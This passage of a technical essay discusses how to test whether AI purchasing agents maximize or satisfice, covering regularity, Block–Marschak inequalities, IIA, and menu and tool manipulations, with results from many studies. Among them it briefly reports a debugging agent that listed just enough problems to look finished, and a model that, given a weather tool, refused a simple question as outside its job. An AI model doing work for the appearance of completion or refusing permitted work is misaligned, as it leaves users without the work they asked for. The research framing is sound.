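| a, b, c, d, e | a 100% | a, b and c 33.3% each | a 50%, e 50% |
| b, c, d, e | b 100% | b and c 50% each | b 50%, e 50% |
| c, d, e | c 100% | c 100% | c 50%, e 50% |
| d, e | d 100% | d 100% | d 50%, e 50% |

The maximizer and the satisficer choose differently only when at least two offers cost less than $130. Testing the agent only on {c, d, e} and {d, e} therefore can't show which it is, no matter how many rollouts the experimenter runs.

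The thirds and halves in the satisficer's column assume a uniform search order. If the agent looks at a first in most runs, it might choose a 80% of the time and b and c 10% each. But with full support, the agent never chooses d or e while a, b or c is in stock, and never chooses e over d, whatever the search order. An uneven split among the cheap offers is therefore not evidence against satisficing, but regularly choosing d when a is available would be.

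The agent in the last column follows a random utility model but fails both conditions. It orders b half the time from {b, c, d, e} but never when a is also in stock, so b is neither always chosen nor all-or-nothing. It also breaks SARP, because its choices from the full menu imply that e is strictly better than b, while its choices from the menu without a imply that b is at least as good as e.

A satisficer's frequencies show which offers are good enough, how it ranks the ones that aren't, and how likely it is to reach one good-enough offer before another. They don't show whether it likes a better than b, because differences above the threshold don't affect its behavior. They also don't locate the threshold precisely, because any figure from $125 up to just under $180 gives the same orders.

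Leaving out menus makes this worse. Suppose the experimenter runs only {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and the agent orders d every time it can. The data then fit thresholds of $130 and $180 equally well. Running the full menu would distinguish the two thresholds, because an agent with a $180 threshold would order d in a quarter of those runs.

### One search distribution for all menus

The model so far lets the search order follow one distribution on {a, b} and a different one on {a, b, e}. A stricter version uses a single distribution over the orders of all five offers. The agent draws an order from this distribution and skips any offer that is out of stock.

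This satisficer behaves like a random utility model. Each search order corresponds to a ranking that places the good-enough options first, in the order the agent reaches them, and the others below them by utility. Choosing the highest-ranked available option gives the same result as satisficing. This satisficer therefore obeys regularity, as every random utility model does.

Regularity is not the only thing that follows, though. The full set of restrictions on a random utility model is known as the Block–Marschak inequalities, after the mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak, who published them in 1960. Aguiar and colleagues give an example that satisfies regularity and still breaks one of them. Suppose an agent chooses w with these probabilities:

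| Menu | Probability of choosing w |
|---|---|
| w, x | 0.20 |
| w, x, y | 0.19 |
| w, x, z | 0.19 |
| w, x, y, z | 0.17 |

Adding an option never raises w's share, so regularity holds. But these shares cannot arise if each choice follows a ranking drawn from one fixed distribution. If they did, w would rank above x in 20% of draws. Adding y lowers w's share by one percentage point, so w would rank above x but below y in 1% of draws. The same is true of z. Adding both y and z could therefore lower w's share by at most two points, but the actual drop is three.

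The inequality expresses this as a sum:

p(w, {w, x}) − p(w, {w, x, y}) − p(w, {w, x, z}) + p(w, {w, x, y, z}) = 0.20 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17 = −0.01

Under a random utility model, this sum is the probability that w beats x but loses to both y and z, so it can't be negative. For a satisficer, if all four are good enough, it is the probability of reaching w before x but after both y and z.

In general, take any menu A and any option x on it. Over all menus D that contain everything in A, add up p(x, D), with a plus sign if D has an even number of extra options and a minus sign if it has an odd number:

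f(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|D∖A| p(x, D) ≥ 0

Here |D∖A| is the number of options in D that are not in A. A random utility model fits the data if and only if no such sum is negative. Five offers give 31 menus and 80 inequalities.

If the experiment covers every menu, the always-chosen condition, SARP and the Block–Marschak inequalities together characterize a satisficer with full support and one search distribution. Without full support, only the Block–Marschak inequalities remain, so choice frequencies can't distinguish satisficing from random utility. For example, the agent in the last column of the predictions table could be a satisficer that accepts any offer, starts at the cheap end of the list in half its runs and at the expensive end in the other half, and looks at c first only if the offers on one side of it are out of stock.

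In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) ran this kind of test on two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model chose among 18 Apple Watches on 8,807 menus. The researchers queried each model 2,000 times per menu, with the list in random order each time. Eighteen options have more than six quadrillion possible rankings, too many to check one by one, so they used the Block–Marschak inequalities and treated the probabilities on untested menus as unknowns. They then measured how far the observed frequencies were from the nearest ones that a random utility model could produce. They rejected random utility for both models, with a distance of 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

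Because the list order was random, a satisficer that reads down the list with a fixed threshold would have had the same search distribution on every menu, and so would have passed. Occasional slips don't explain the failure either. An agent that picks its favorite 95% of the time and otherwise picks at random still follows a random utility model, provided the 95% doesn't change with the menu. So the models' rankings, their standards or their attention must have varied with the menu. But the models had to answer with a single number from a short list, and an agent that searches for offers might behave differently.

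On a shopping site, a single search distribution may also be a poor assumption, because the site decides what appears first. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of purchasing agents on sites that try to steer them, found that failed runs often ended after the agent had compared only a few visible options. In one comparison, making a product more prominent raised the number of runs in which agents visited it from 45 to 60 out of 60, and the number in which they bought it from 0 to 48. Search order can't explain all of this, because a satisficer buys the first product it examines that meets its threshold, and agents had visited this one in 45 runs without buying it. Prominence seems to have changed how the agents valued the product as well as when they saw it.

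### What the frequencies cannot separate

A satisficer with full support makes the same choices as a maximizer that is indifferent among its top options and picks among them at random. The purchasing agent that splits its orders between a, b and c may be stopping at the first offer under $130, or it may be reading all five pages, deciding that anything under $130 is equally good, and picking at random. Aguiar and colleagues point out that the two models are equivalent, so more rollouts and more menus can't distinguish them, but a record of which pages the agent opened might. A maximizer that takes the effort of searching into account can also stop early, and the experimenter needs some control over the search order to identify one.

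An agent that chooses each option at least once from every menu that contains it also passes automatically. Every option then counts as always chosen, so the always-chosen condition restricts nothing. No option is ever strictly better than another, so SARP can't fail. The agent's choices fit a satisficer whose threshold every option meets, even if it chooses a 99% of the time and e once in a thousand runs.

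Taken literally, this describes every language model that samples its output. Buchanan and Foster note that the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero. So the theorems are useful only if the experimenter decides in advance how rare a choice must be to count as "never". Without such a rule, a single stray order for e on each menu would be enough to classify a nearly perfect maximizer as a satisficer that accepts anything.

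### What a violation of regularity rules out

Suppose adding an option clearly raises the share of an old one. Some of the candidates are then finished, but several survive.

| Type of agent | Can adding an option raise an old option's share? |
|---|---|
| Maximizer with a strict ranking | No |
| Any random utility model | No |
| Satisficer with one threshold and one search distribution | No |
| Satisficer whose search distribution varies with the menu | Yes |
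| Satisficer whose threshold varies with the menu | Yes |
| Maximizer that breaks ties differently on different menus | Yes |
| Agent that takes the best option it notices | Yes |

In the earlier example, b's share rose from 40% to 55% when e came into stock. A satisficer with a $130 threshold could produce this increase without ever ordering e, if adding e changed the results page so that b appeared above a more often. An indifferent maximizer could also produce it, if how it broke ties depended on what else was on the page.

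A threshold that moves with the menu can have a similar effect. *Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) shows that a satisficer of this kind can violate regularity. Suppose the agent accepts both a and b when only those two are in stock, and orders a in 60% of runs. If adding e raises the threshold so that only a meets it, a's share rises to 100%.

Finally, an agent may maximize over only the offers it notices. *A Random Attention Model* covers a wide class of such agents, provided that removing an option outside a given set never makes the agent less likely to notice exactly that set. Suppose that from {a, b} the agent notices both offers in 60% of runs and only b in 40%. It always orders the cheapest offer it has noticed, so it orders b in 40% of runs. When e is added, the agent notices only b in 35% of runs, b and e but not a in 20%, and a in the remaining 45%. Now b's share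 rises to 55%, although the agent's ranking has not changed.

A violation of regularity therefore refutes the claim that the agent examines every option and applies a strict ranking, whether fixed or random, but it doesn't refute satisficing in general. An experimenter who plans to count a violation against satisficing has to state in advance that the hypothesis includes one threshold and one search distribution, and needs a reason to think the setup makes both assumptions plausible.

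### A goal set by the task or a goal inferred from the choices

All the tests so far check whether *some* ranking could explain the agent's choices. An agent that always orders the most expensive part in stock passes every one of them because it maximizes a strict ranking, but a company that wanted cheap parts would still have good reason to switch it off.

Even "some ranking" is ambiguous. It can mean one stable ranking or a stable mixture of several, and an experimenter has to specify which is being tested. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes a case in which an agent chooses x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% of the time, and x over z only 40% of the time. A random utility model fits these numbers, so a stable mixture of rankings can produce them. Yet the majority choices form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

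When the task sets the goal, the ranking is known before the first run. If the instruction is to find the cheapest part, maximizing means ordering a whenever it is in stock, then b, and so on. One menu can be enough to refute this, because frequent orders for b while a is available are failures regardless of what the agent orders from other menus. An agent told to find the lowest price also fails if it orders a $125 part when a $100 part is available, even if it is indifferent between them. An agent that always meets the set goal has a stable ranking, but an agent can also have a stable ranking that differs from the one the goal sets.

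One recorded purchase can therefore mean different things under the two approaches. *MemoryArena* (2026) describes how several models handled the same task, buying a gel moisturizer. GPT-5-mini opened the first result, at $19.99, and bought it. Claude and Gemini models kept looking and found a suitable one for $13.45. The benchmark calls GPT-5-mini's behavior satisficing. The goal was a brightening product at the best price, so GPT-5-mini missed the better deal. Without that goal, the purchase would fit a maximizer that preferred the first brand just as well.

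Setting the agent's goal also makes results harder to interpret, because a failure may show incompetence and a success may show only that the agent obeys. To find an agent's default preferences, the experimenter has to leave the goal open. Buchanan and Foster did this in their investment study and found that all twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. They found stable tendencies, such as a preference for tasks whose ideal answer resembles what the model writes by default, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Such results are more direct evidence of whether training produces maximizers than a test in which the user has asked for the maximum.

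In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a mock shopping page with eight products. When the prompt named a color, a brand or a budget that only one product met, GPT-4o always chose that product. In another test, the prompt asked only for a good product, and the eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one in 25.8% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 63.7%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%.

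Part of the gap surely comes from perception, since a color is easier to spot than a 1% discount, and in some failures the model's explanation described all the prices as equal. In other failures, the explanation mentioned the lower price but called it a display error or cited a preference for the standard price. Because the open prompt didn't ask for the cheapest product, that preference could be part of an unusual ranking rather than a mistake.

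### How the instruction can decide the result

The wording of the instruction can largely determine whether the purchasing agent looks like a maximizer or a satisficer, because the agent may only be doing what it was asked. A competent agent told to find the cheapest suitable part will order option a nearly every time. If the instruction is to find one that will do, it may well take the first offer under $130.

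Adding one sentence to a prompt can make an agent much more sensitive to price. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a prompt that asked for a good product and told the model to ignore positions on the page. They then added "The user is price sensitive." Using a statistical model, they estimated that a 10% price cut raised the odds of the agent buying a product by about 20% without the added sentence and by 165% with it.

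We can get a rough idea of what this would mean for the purchasing agent by applying the two estimates to its five offers and assuming that only price matters.

| Offer | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 31% | 27% | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| With the sentence | 65% | 27% | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Both rows use the same model and the same offers, and neither shows a strict maximizer. An experimenter who saw only the bottom row and treated anything under 1% as zero would conclude that a, b and c are good enough and that d and e are not. From the top row alone, the same experimenter would conclude that the agent accepts anything.

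Instructions unrelated to the goal can matter as much as the goal itself. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) asks its shopping agent for "the best product" and also tells it to visit every tab and take notes. An agent that obeys can't satisfice by stopping at the first good offer. The prompt used by Allouah and colleagues works against satisficing less obviously. It asks for "a good" product but also requires the agent to explain how every available product performed on its criteria.

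Wording can also change how thoroughly an agent works on the same task. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) compared system prompts for a debugging agent. With the ordinary prompt, the agent listed enough problems to look finished and then stopped. With a prompt that expressed trust, it investigated each lead in depth. The paper describes this as a move from satisficing to maximizing. It uses the terms loosely, since the agent had no fixed menu of outcomes, but the same change in stopping behavior could shift choice frequencies in a purchasing test.

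An agent may not adopt the procedure its prompt describes. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) told agents about a user's values, such as frugality. This moved them away from the default first item on the screen, but in shopping tasks they tended to stop at the first item they could justify as frugal instead of searching for the cheapest. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when agents stop searching for evidence, found that permission to answer without evidence made the model Qwen3-8B stop earlier, regardless of what its searches had found. Even when the prompt stated a stopping rule, the model followed it only partly. An experimenter who writes "stop at the first part under $130" therefore can't assume that the agent has a $130 threshold.

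All the menus in a test need the same instruction, word for word. If the prompt mentions price on one menu and not on another, a change in b's share may come from the prompt. Rawat warns that revealed-preference tests on language models are sensitive to the prompt, so it also makes sense to repeat the whole test with different instructions and report a separate conclusion for each.

| Instruction | Always orders a | Splits between a, b and c |
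|---|---|---|
| "Order the cheapest suitable part" | Does as told | Falls short of the set goal |
| "Order any suitable part under $130" | Goes beyond what the task requires | Does as told |
| "Order a suitable part" | Maximizes by default | Satisfices by default, or is indifferent |

Choices that go against the instruction are the most informative. If the agent keeps ordering a after being told that anything under $130 will do, something other than the wording must be drawing it to the lowest price, unless the page lists the cheapest offer first. Splitting its orders among a, b and c under this instruction is little evidence either way, because all three satisfy the request equally well and an agent that maximizes compliance would also be indifferent among them. If the agent still splits its orders when told to find the cheapest part, and it can read the prices correctly, it is stopping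 short of a goal it was explicitly given.

The open instruction comes closest to testing what the agent does by default, but it is not neutral. A model trained on human text will probably infer that a company prefers to pay less, and may order *a* for that reason. To measure how much this inference matters, the experimenter can add a sentence to the open instruction saying that the company doesn't mind what it pays within the listed range. If *a*'s share then falls from 100% to a third, the agent was maximizing a goal it had attributed to the user.

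## Adding and removing tools and options

The experimenter can keep the instruction fixed and vary the tools and options available to the agent. A change is useful if a maximizer, a satisficer and a context-sensitive chooser would react to it differently. A context-sensitive chooser values an option differently depending on which other options are available.

### Changes to the menu

The table lists the changes roughly in the order an experimenter would use them. The maximizer searches for the lowest price. The satisficer has a threshold of $130 and reads a shuffled list, so every search order is equally likely.

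| Change | Maximizer | Satisficer | Context-sensitive chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all pairs and triples | Always orders the cheapest | Splits evenly among offers under $130, or orders the cheapest if there are none | Pairs may form a cycle or fail to predict the triples |
| Take a out of the full menu | Moves to b | b and c each rise from 33% to 50% | May move to an offer it never ordered before, such as d |
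| Add a worse offer at $210 | No change | No change | Odds between the old offers may shift |
| Add a worse offer at $128 | No change | Orders it in 25% of runs | Odds between the old offers may shift |
| Add a near-duplicate of b to {a, b} | Stays with a | a falls from 50% to 33% | a may rise or fall |
| Pad with unsuitable products | No change | No change | Shares may drift as the list grows |

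Five offers make ten pairs and ten triples. Choices from the pairs reveal cycles. If the agent has a clear favorite in every pair, the experimenter needs to look only for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains one. Suppose the agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a. Then a, c and d form a cycle if it prefers a to c, and a, b and c form one if it prefers c to a. The triples show whether choices from pairs predict choices from larger menus. An agent might choose a over b, a over e and b over e, yet choose b when all three are in stock because b now has the middle price. People often do this, and psychologists call it the compromise effect.

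Removing the offer the agent chose is the quickest way to find its ranking. As a, b and c sell out one after another, a maximizer orders its next-best offer each time, so four menus are enough to rank all five offers. Removing an offer the agent never orders is also a useful test, because it should not change the choice of a maximizer or a satisficer. If the agent switches from a to b when e sells out, e was influencing the choice even though the agent never ordered it. Since each new menu depends on earlier results, the experimenter should decide in advance on a rule for choosing the next one.

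Adding a worse offer distinguishes maximizing from satisficing only if the offer is still good enough. A maximizer ignores a new offer at $128, but a satisficer orders it whenever it comes first. Both ignore a new offer at $210, so if adding it changes an agent's choices, that suggests an effect of context. To produce such an effect, the offers need a second attribute, such as delivery time. Suppose a costs $100 and arrives in ten days, while c costs $125 and arrives in two. A new offer that costs $140 and arrives in three days is worse than c on both price and delivery, but it arrives sooner than a. People tend to shift towards the option that is clearly better than the new one, as with the nice pen, and an agent that did the same would order c more often.

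IIA gives implausible predictions when a new option nearly duplicates an existing one. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route, and the commuter doesn't care about color. IIA requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, so each of the three options gets a third. The car's share falls even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in his 1960 review of the book in which Luce proposed IIA. In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed an alternative called elimination by aspects, in which the chooser picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. The two buses share every feature that matters, so they survive or drop out together. The car keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter.

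For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of the blue bus is a second supplier, b′, that sells the same part as b for $110. A satisficer reading a shuffled list behaves as Luce predicts, because each acceptable listing is equally likely to come first. An agent that ranks a highest in half its runs and the $110 part highest in the other half behaves as Tversky predicts, because it orders a in half its runs however many suppliers sell the $110 part. Adding b′ therefore shows whether an offer's share depends on the number of competing listings or the number of different kinds of offer. The experimenter should record orders from b and b′ separately and also report their sum.

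We shouldn't expect b and b′ to split their share evenly. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models groups of five interchangeable tools and repeated each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. Even so, between 25% and 37% of each model's choices would have had to go to a different tool to make the split even. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request. When no tool stood out, models relied on list position instead. An experimenter can cancel the effect of wording by swapping the descriptions of b and b′ in half the runs.

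Some harnesses show the model only a shortlist of tools that a search program has picked, and extra near-duplicates can crowd the original off that list. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, found that this happened within ten rounds in 89% of the trials they ran to test for it. An agent that never saw b has not rejected it, so the experimenter should switch the shortlist off or log its contents.

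Padding the list with items that don't meet the specification, such as staplers and printer paper, comes last because it mostly tests whether the agent can cope with a long list. The agent can still order a stapler, and that order will count as "anything else" unless staplers have their own outcome class.

### What removing a tool takes away

Suppose each supplier has its own ordering tool, and the experimenter deletes the one for b. This removes an outcome if no other tool can order b, but only a route to that outcome if a general order form still can. Either way, the deletion also shortens the prompt by removing the tool's description, and it may remove other text too. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, removing a set of tools also removes the related prompt instructions, although the model, task and budget stay the same.

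Five conditions can separate these effects.

| Condition | Can the agent order b? | Is b's tool in the prompt? | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Disabled | No | Yes | Full |
| Hidden, but the order form sells b | Yes | No | Padded to full |
| Removed and padded | No | No | Padded to full |
| Removed | No | No | Shorter |

Comparing the baseline with the disabled-tool condition shows the effect of losing the outcome. Comparing the baseline with the hidden-tool condition shows the effect of losing a route and its description. The last two conditions differ only in length.

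The agent discovers that a tool is disabled only by calling it. The failed call lengthens the run and may make the agent wary of other suppliers. The experimenter could instead give every tool a status line that reads "in stock" or "sold out". This avoids the failed call, but "sold out" might suggest that b was popular. If both versions give the same result, neither side effect is likely to explain it.

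Merely listing a tool can greatly change a model's behavior. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. With a related but unnecessary tool available, such as one that looks up astronomical data, they answered 63.5% correctly, even though they could still give any answer they could have given without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently took the tool as a description of its job. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, barely changed.

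Removing a tool that seems minor can accidentally remove an outcome too. Yan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *The Menu Is an Execution Prior*, give the example of emailing a customer a receipt, which requires the email tool as well as tools that look up the order, create the receipt and find the customer's address. In their experiment, the same agent completed 224 of 304 tasks with a standard menu of 32 tools, and 273 with a menu of the same size that a program had chosen and ordered to include such prerequisites. For 27 of the 50 tasks that the agent could complete only with the second menu, the standard menu lacked at least one of the tools needed. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) reports an experiment that removed some of a coding agent's data sources but kept the command line, because the agent used it to reach the data sources.

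The experimenter should also remove tools before the run starts, because removing a tool partway through doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a test in which an agent harness used a temporary arithmetic tool to double 21 and saved a report. After the tool was removed, the harness refused further calls to it, but the report was still there. Likewise, deleting an ordering tool halfway through a run won't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

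Keeping the prompt at full length requires filler, and the choice of filler can affect accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models did worse on longer inputs even when the extra text was only whitespace, and concluded that length itself does harm. Liu (2026) qualified this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, which tested whether small open models could find a four-digit code in a long text. With about 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence around the code, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 96% to 99% accurate. When Liu hid the same filler from the model but kept its positions, accuracy fell to about half. When the surrounding text consisted of statements in the same format as the one with the code, accuracy fell below a quarter.

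On a multiple-choice exam, 4,096 tokens of whitespace also cut the same model's accuracy, from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. So the best padding is probably ordinary, visible text that doesn't resemble an offer or a tool. Liu's retrieval models had at most three billion parameters, so a pilot should check that the padding doesn't harm the performance of the agent being tested.

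### The pre-registered test of Jev

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) covers near-duplicates, other added options and padding in a single pre-registered design. It reports 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev labeled bank customers' queries, requests to a digital assistant and, as a control, news articles. The researchers fixed the hypotheses, texts, added options and analysis code before the first measurement.

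To test IIA, Rajput and colleagues measured how adding a third option, C, changed Jev's odds between A, the correct label for a text, and B, the wrong label that Jev had rated most likely in a preliminary run. They measured this on the texts where Jev gave A and B at least 5% each, which were about a quarter of the total.

They tried five versions of C on every text: a label from an unrelated subject, a random label from the same set, the label most similar to A, the label most similar to B, and a paraphrase of B. To balance positions, they ran {A, B} in both orders and {A, B, C} in all six.

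Jev's answers vary between identical calls, so some difference would appear even if C had no effect. The study removes this noise with a statistic it calls the squared excess. Let L be the logarithm of the odds of A against B, and let ΔL be the change in L when C is added. The researchers measured each option list twice. If n₂ is the difference between the two measurements without C, and n₃ the difference with C, the squared excess is

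y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

Suppose the true change is 0.2 and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, ΔL² is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. Each repeat difference contains two errors, so n₂² and n₃² each average 0.02, as does half their sum. Subtracting this leaves 0.04, the square of the true change. The average of y therefore estimates the squared effect without the noise, and its square root gives the typical size of the shift.

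On the two main sets of texts, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats (natural-log units), against run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. If the purchasing agent were split 60–40 between a and b, a shift of 0.20 nats towards a would make the split about 65–35, and 0.52 would make it about 72–28. The effect was statistically significant for all ten combinations of added option and main text set. The paraphrase had the largest effect. On the banking texts, it changed Jev's top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for the other additions and 1% for repeating the call with nothing added.

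Adding a label similar to B moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats, so the new label took probability mainly from the option it resembled. An attraction effect, like the one with the pens, would have moved the odds towards B. A label similar to A had no detectable effect when it came last on the list. The effect of similar options depended on their position. Listing the paraphrase first instead of last increased its effect from 0.36 to 0.57 nats, so a study that always added the new option at the end would have underestimated the effect.

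A shift in the odds between A and B violates IIA, but many stable choosers also violate it. However, the unrelated label, C, received at most 0.1% of the probability on average and still moved the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. If C takes almost no probability from A and B, a shift in their odds means that one of them gained probability. That would violate regularity, which no random utility model can do. This is only an inference from the study's averages, because the study leaves a direct test of regularity for future work and Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest percentage point.

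The paraphrase of B plays the part of the blue bus. Luce's and Tversky's theories make opposite predictions about it, and Jev matched neither.

| | Correct label | B and its paraphrase together | Paraphrase's part of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's prediction | About 49% | About 51% | Half |
| Tversky's prediction | 65.6% | 34.4% | Half |
| Observed | 64.0% | 36.0% | About a third |

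The correct label kept nearly all its probability, close to Tversky's prediction, but Jev didn't treat the paraphrase as equivalent to the original. The odds of A against B alone rose by a factor of 1.44, whereas Luce predicts no change and Tversky predicts a doubling. Under the rules set in advance, this result was classified as "intermediate". As expected, a comparison model that scores every option separately came close to Luce's prediction, and A lost much of its probability to the paraphrase.

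The shifts also grew with the number of options and showed no sign of leveling off.

| Options on the list | 4 | 32 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift, unrelated padding | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Typical shift, padding from the same subject first | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unrelated padding | 85.2% | 84.7% | 81.4% |

A shift of 1.02 nats changes the odds by a factor of almost three. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call had practically no effect, which suggests that the shifts depend on the options rather than the length of the call, although Jev may process each question separately. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated the shifts, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate.

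These results cover only single choices by one version of one model. Jev has no tools, doesn't search, and chooses among labels of which one is correct. Jev also outputs its probabilities, whereas an agent's choice probabilities come from counting its choices across rollouts. An agent that opens supplier pages and compares prices might correct a small initial shift or build on it. The study is most useful as a template for experimental design, since the added options, balanced orders and repeat measurements also work with rollouts.

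### Adding a plainly worse investment

In the investment study by Buchanan and Foster, the third asset had a lower expected return and higher risk than the other two, and its effect varied widely between models. Each model's IIA score equals 1 if the odds between the first two assets stay the same, and it approaches 0 as they change more. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4 (31B). In a single comparison, a score of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

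All twelve models could recognize a bad asset, since in separate two-asset menus they consistently ranked an asset above one with a lower return and higher risk. Models that favored a particular position on the list tended to have low IIA scores, even though Buchanan and Foster reversed the order of the menus and averaged the results to cancel this preference. Perhaps sensitivity to layout causes both the position preference and the low scores.

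These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent between the options, so an experimenter who counts choices across rollouts could easily miss them. If the odds in favor of one asset fall from 10,000:1 to about 650:1, the model still picks it almost every time. The experimenter should add the worse option to pairs of offers where the agent already picks each one fairly often.

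### When a longer menu lowers success

Studies of tool menus mostly measure whether the agent completes its task. *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) ran seven models through office tasks with 25, 100 or 250 tools, for 26,460 runs in all. In the main test, agents that saw every tool succeeded in 32.1% of runs and averaged 56,062 tokens and 2.78 wrong tool calls per run. When a filter showed them only the tools required for the next step, they succeeded in 85.7% of runs and averaged 1,125 tokens and 0.53 wrong calls.

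A short tool list alone doesn't explain this improvement. When a filter showed agents the five tools whose descriptions best matched the task's wording, they succeeded in only 22.1% of runs and made 2.56 wrong tool calls per run. That filter ignored how far the task had progressed. The successful filter showed an average of 0.99 tools at a time, which left the agent almost no choice, so an experimenter who used it would learn almost nothing about the agent's preferences.

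Smaller changes also affect which tool a model picks. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. They distinguish whether the right tool was on the list, whether the model chose it, and whether the call worked, but only the model's choice comes close to a preference.

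Extra tools can also change how an agent works without changing what it can achieve. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests agents that can operate a computer through tools or the screen interface, showing the agent all 158 tools instead of a relevant selection cut accuracy from 20.5% to 15.5%. The agent also used tools less on tasks where they help, although it could reach the same results through the screen. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that enabling tools generally made web agents use more tokens, and that only one of the three systems tested needed fewer steps with tools.

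If a price-maximizing agent orders item a in 90% of runs from a short menu and 75% from a long one, it may just have more trouble finding a on the long menu. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested models by having them find the one misspelled Korean sentence on a list, which was lengthened from 4 sentences to 100. On the harder set, HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 21.2%. The right answer was the same throughout, so a change in preference can't explain the drop. The model had started picking from the top of the list, choosing one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the answer was there. Tests with padding suggested that the difficulty came from comparing the candidates and had little to do with the length of the text.

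The harness can produce the same fall in success. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of model and harness settings on identical tasks while increasing the visible tools from 8 to 128. The extra tools looked like the useful ones but returned no records in 13,158 trial calls. Success fell by 17.5 points when the full list stayed visible, and by 12.3 points when the harness shortened the list after the agent's first call to a useful tool.

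Most of the 12.3-point drop came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. With a long menu, some models used up the limit before acting, often on reasoning alone, and the harness ended the run. Of the 411 runs that ended this way on the longest menu, 391 hadn't made a single tool call. In the six worst-affected combinations, raising the limit sixteenfold reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. The grading program labeled 849 failures as tool-selection mistakes, although the agent called no tool in any of them. The limit doesn't explain every loss, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points while almost never reaching it.

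A preference test would count runs like these as "no action", which is already on every menu. If padding the menu raises the share of "no action" from 10% to 25%, the data appear to violate regularity, even if the harness cut short all the extra runs. Discarding those runs would bias the sample, because longer menus cause more of them. It is better to raise the limit during the pilot until runs with even the longest menu rarely reach it, and to record how every run ended alongside its outcome class.

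The experimenter can also run the long menu with the instruction to order the cheapest suitable part. If the agent does this reliably, it can find offer a and read its price, so confusion is a poor explanation for ordering a less often under the open instruction. A change of preference becomes more plausible if the agent replaces a with one particular offer, wherever that offer appears on the list. If its choices are instead spread among whatever is near the top, "no action" and assorted mistakes, the agent is probably confused.

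## Controlling and recording the order of search

An agent that picks from near the top of a long list may be confused, or it may be a satisficer that reads down the list and stops at the first offer under $130. The purchase looks the same either way, so to distinguish the two, the experimenter needs to know which offers the agent had seen when it stopped. Controlling the order of the offers also helps.

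### What a record of the search adds

Suppose the purchasing agent has a threshold of $130 and always reads the offers in the order c, b, a, d, e. It buys c whenever c is in stock, b if c is gone, and a if both are gone. With only d and e left, it buys d. These purchases fit a strict ranking with c at the top, so the agent passes every test for a maximizer. In the lecture *Search and Satisficing* (2017), Dean makes the general point that a satisficer whose search order never changes cannot be distinguished from a utility maximizer. If the order can change freely from menu to menu, any purchases are consistent with satisficing. Even under full support, a satisficer looks the same as a maximizer that is indifferent among the cheap offers.

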